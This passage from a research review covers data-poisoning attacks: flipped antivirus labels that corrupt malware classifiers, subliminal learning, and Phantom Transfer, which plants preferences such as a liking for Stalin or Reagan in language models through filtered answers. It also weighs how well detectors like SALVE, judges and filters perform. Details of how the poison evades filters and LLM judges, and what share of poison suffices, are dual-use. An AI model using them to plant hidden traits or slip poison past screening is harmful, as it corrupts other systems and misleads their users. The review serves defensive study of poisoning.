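Developers often take their labels from antivirus engines, which rely heavily on matching specific byte patterns. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a tiny change to a file can reverse an engine's verdict while hardly changing the file's features. A classifier trained on altered copies of a file, all with the false label, then tends to misjudge the original. The researchers targeted 30 harmful and 30 harmless files and tested eight classifiers. In the largest attack, the altered copies made up 3.7% of the training data.

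They tried six defences. Five filtered out the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was enough in principle to remove all the poison. The sixth trained models on five separate parts of the data and combined their answers.

| Source of labels | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 antivirus engines | 92% | 82% to 87% |
| Microsoft Defender | 98% | 89% to 93% |

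These figures are averages over the eight classifiers. The largest single drop, from 100% to 55%, occurred when a filter removed the examples with suspicious losses from the training data of a classifier that treats files as images.

Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the filters cannot find the poison because it is too similar to normal files. That may be right, but they report how often the attack succeeded, not how much poison the filters removed. With labels from 13 engines and no defence, halving the number of altered copies lowered the attack's success from 92% to 83%, about as much as the defences did. So a filter could have removed around half of the poison and made little difference to the attack's success.

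The poison is also repetitive, a weakness that none of these filters was designed to look for. It consists of up to 100 slightly different copies of each target, much as BackTime repeats one target pattern hundreds of times. The researchers recommend that developers look for near-identical files and limit how many enter the training set, though they did not test this. They also recommend running doubtful files in an isolated environment, which can show what a program does regardless of its label.

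The attack was less complete on VirusTotal, a public service that combines about 70 engines. Altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for many developers to label them as malware. Altered malware went from an average of 52 detections to 29, still far too many for a harmless label.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 (published in *Nature* in April 2026) that a language model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

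People can read the numbers, but they cannot find anything about cats in them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data, and also gave a model hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *From Data to Behavior* with four data sets that shift a model's preferences towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both scored zero on all four. The researchers say that human annotators cannot reliably identify such data either, but their main comparison covers only automated methods.

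Their own method uses the model that is about to be trained. It averages the model's internal representations of the data, adds the average to the model's internal state while the model answers questions, and checks whether the answers change. For pandas, it predicted that Qwen3-14B would go from choosing the animal 13% of the time to 26%, and the real figure after training was 30%. For Reagan, it predicted 22%, but the real figure was 98%. For New York, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the preference fell to 3%. A defender would probably do worse, because the researchers knew which subjects to ask about and added the average at whichever strength gave the best result.

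A better detector came in September 2026. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write the data. In symbols, they look for the instruction s that minimises the average of

−log p(y | x, s),

where x is a question in the data, y is the answer and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the teacher's real instruction gives the lowest value. Since nobody can try every possible instruction, their method, SALVE, first finds a string of numerical vectors that works well in place of an instruction. It then asks the model to put the vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

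SALVE ran five times on each of four sets of number sequences, and 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered named the right animal. Seven methods that search for text in other ways never named the right animal. SALVE also worked on data from models whose students barely picked up the trait, so a harmless result after training does not show that the data has no signal.

The signal is not faint to an inspector who has the right model and guesses the teacher's instruction. The average loss (the quantity in the formula) was 0.516 with the model's default instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's. If these are natural logarithms averaged per token, as is usual, the difference is about 0.15 bits per token. A hundred tokens would then carry as much evidence as the 2,000 slightly raised readings in the earlier example.

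Hu and colleagues built or selected all their data to carry a trait, so it is unclear how often SALVE would raise a false alarm on ordinary data. In one control, SALVE returned generic instructions for randomly chosen examples of human preferences. It can also invent details, and a single instruction may describe only the strongest effect in a data set.

Other ways of using the model have had mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the trait in a model's internal activations. The model's gradients pointed towards the right animal, but only when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal state instead of instructing it. They say they probably would not have recognised the signal without a list of candidate animals.

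In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait after training. They train copies of one model on several data sets from the same teacher, covering different tasks, and compare how the parameters change. Skills differ from task to task, but the trait should be much the same in each, so their method favours changes that are consistent across the data sets. When they exaggerated the change it found, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method does not require guessing the trait, but it needs several data sets from the suspect teacher.

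Subliminal learning has so far been fairly fragile. It usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and Egan and colleagues cite evidence that it disappears when the instructions used in training and testing differ. According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper, the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, and the mechanism remains unclear.

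### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary questions and answers instead of number sequences. A teacher model answered about 52,000 everyday requests under instructions to be brief and to favour a target: Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained student models on the rest. Unlike the number sequences, this data also affected student models from different families than the teacher's.

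They tested six treatments of the data. One was a control that removed 10% of the data at random. Two compared word frequencies with those in a reference data set, which in the stronger version was a clean copy made in the same way as the poisoned data. Two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge, and in the stronger version they told it the target, the method and the teacher model, and gave it examples. The last had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer.

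None of the four filters that looked for poison flagged more than 6% of it, while the basic versions flagged 4% to 8% of clean data. The next table shows how often the trained models named the target when asked for their favourite, averaged over the four targets. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Treatment of the data | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 57% | 60% |
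| Word frequency, basic | 56% | 63% |
| Word frequency, clean copy as reference | 60% | 61% |
| Judge, basic | 59% | 54% |
| Judge, told about the attack | 52% | 50% |
| Every answer rewritten | 39% | 33% |

Each average comes from about 200 answers, so differences of a few points mean little. Rewriting removed about a third of the effect in GPT-4.1 and nearly half in the smaller model. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from rewriting and from the informed judge marginal, which is fair only for the judge.

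The judge caught every poisoned example from three earlier attacks, which is a good positive control. However, the judge was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the researchers had already used to screen the data, discarding any answer it scored above zero in any of three readings. Its low detection rate therefore partly reflects that screening. A real attacker could screen the poison in the same way, but a different judge might find more of it.

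Five further filters did not reliably stop the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini either. After an isolation forest had filtered the data, the model still named the target 32% to 76% of the time. Another filter was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison. It chose between clean data and the four targets, and was correct about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the data it flagged eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the model still named the other targets 34% to 56% of the time. The poison therefore leaves some trace in the text, and such weak evidence can add up over thousands of answers, although a defender would not normally have labelled examples to train on.

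All the data in the main tests of Phantom Transfer was poisoned, which makes filtering especially hard. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the share of poison mattered more than the amount. 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data may therefore weaken the attack even if nobody can identify the poison. For Souly and colleagues' backdoor, the amount of poison mattered more than the share.

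Questioning the trained model worked better than inspecting the data. A judge that read the model's answers to direct questions flagged a problem in every evaluation of the ordinary attack and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Expertise, volume and access to the model

Only the malware data is too large for people to look through. At ten seconds per item, one person would need 144 hours to read the 52,000 questions and answers, 54 hours to look at the traffic plots, and 28 hours to read a set of 10,000 number sequences. A company that worried about any of these three data sets could afford to have someone look through it.

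Expertise helps most with program files, because an analyst can run a suspicious program and watch what it does. An analyst can't repeat last month's traffic to check the recorded data, although a camera or a neighbouring sensor may have recorded the same traffic independently. Knowing how to read plots helps less when the changes are subtle, as with the smoothed heartbeats.

Neither expertise nor time would help someone reading the number sequences, because their meaning depends on the model that wrote them, and a preference for cats appears nowhere in the numbers. In poisoned traffic data, the target pattern is in the series, and anyone who looks in the right place can see it. Because of this difference, SALVE's successes are no reason to expect that a similar search would find poison in a traffic file, and the failure of text filters on number sequences is no evidence that traffic poison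 is equally hard to see.

Phantom Transfer is an intermediate case. The effect passes between model families and partly survives rewriting, so Draganov and colleagues suspect that it depends on common associations between wording and the target. People can spot some of these associations by reading. For example, the informed judge filtered the data favouring the United Kingdom and removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the rewriting model changed to "trash bags". The researchers thought the remaining examples looked harmless, but neither they nor Lin and colleagues, who studied time series, formally tested human reviewers.

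With malware data, too, the result depends on the detector. Whether the isolation forest detected the simple malware poison depended on the features it received, just as the result for poisoned weather data depended on whether the score covered whole windows or single channels.
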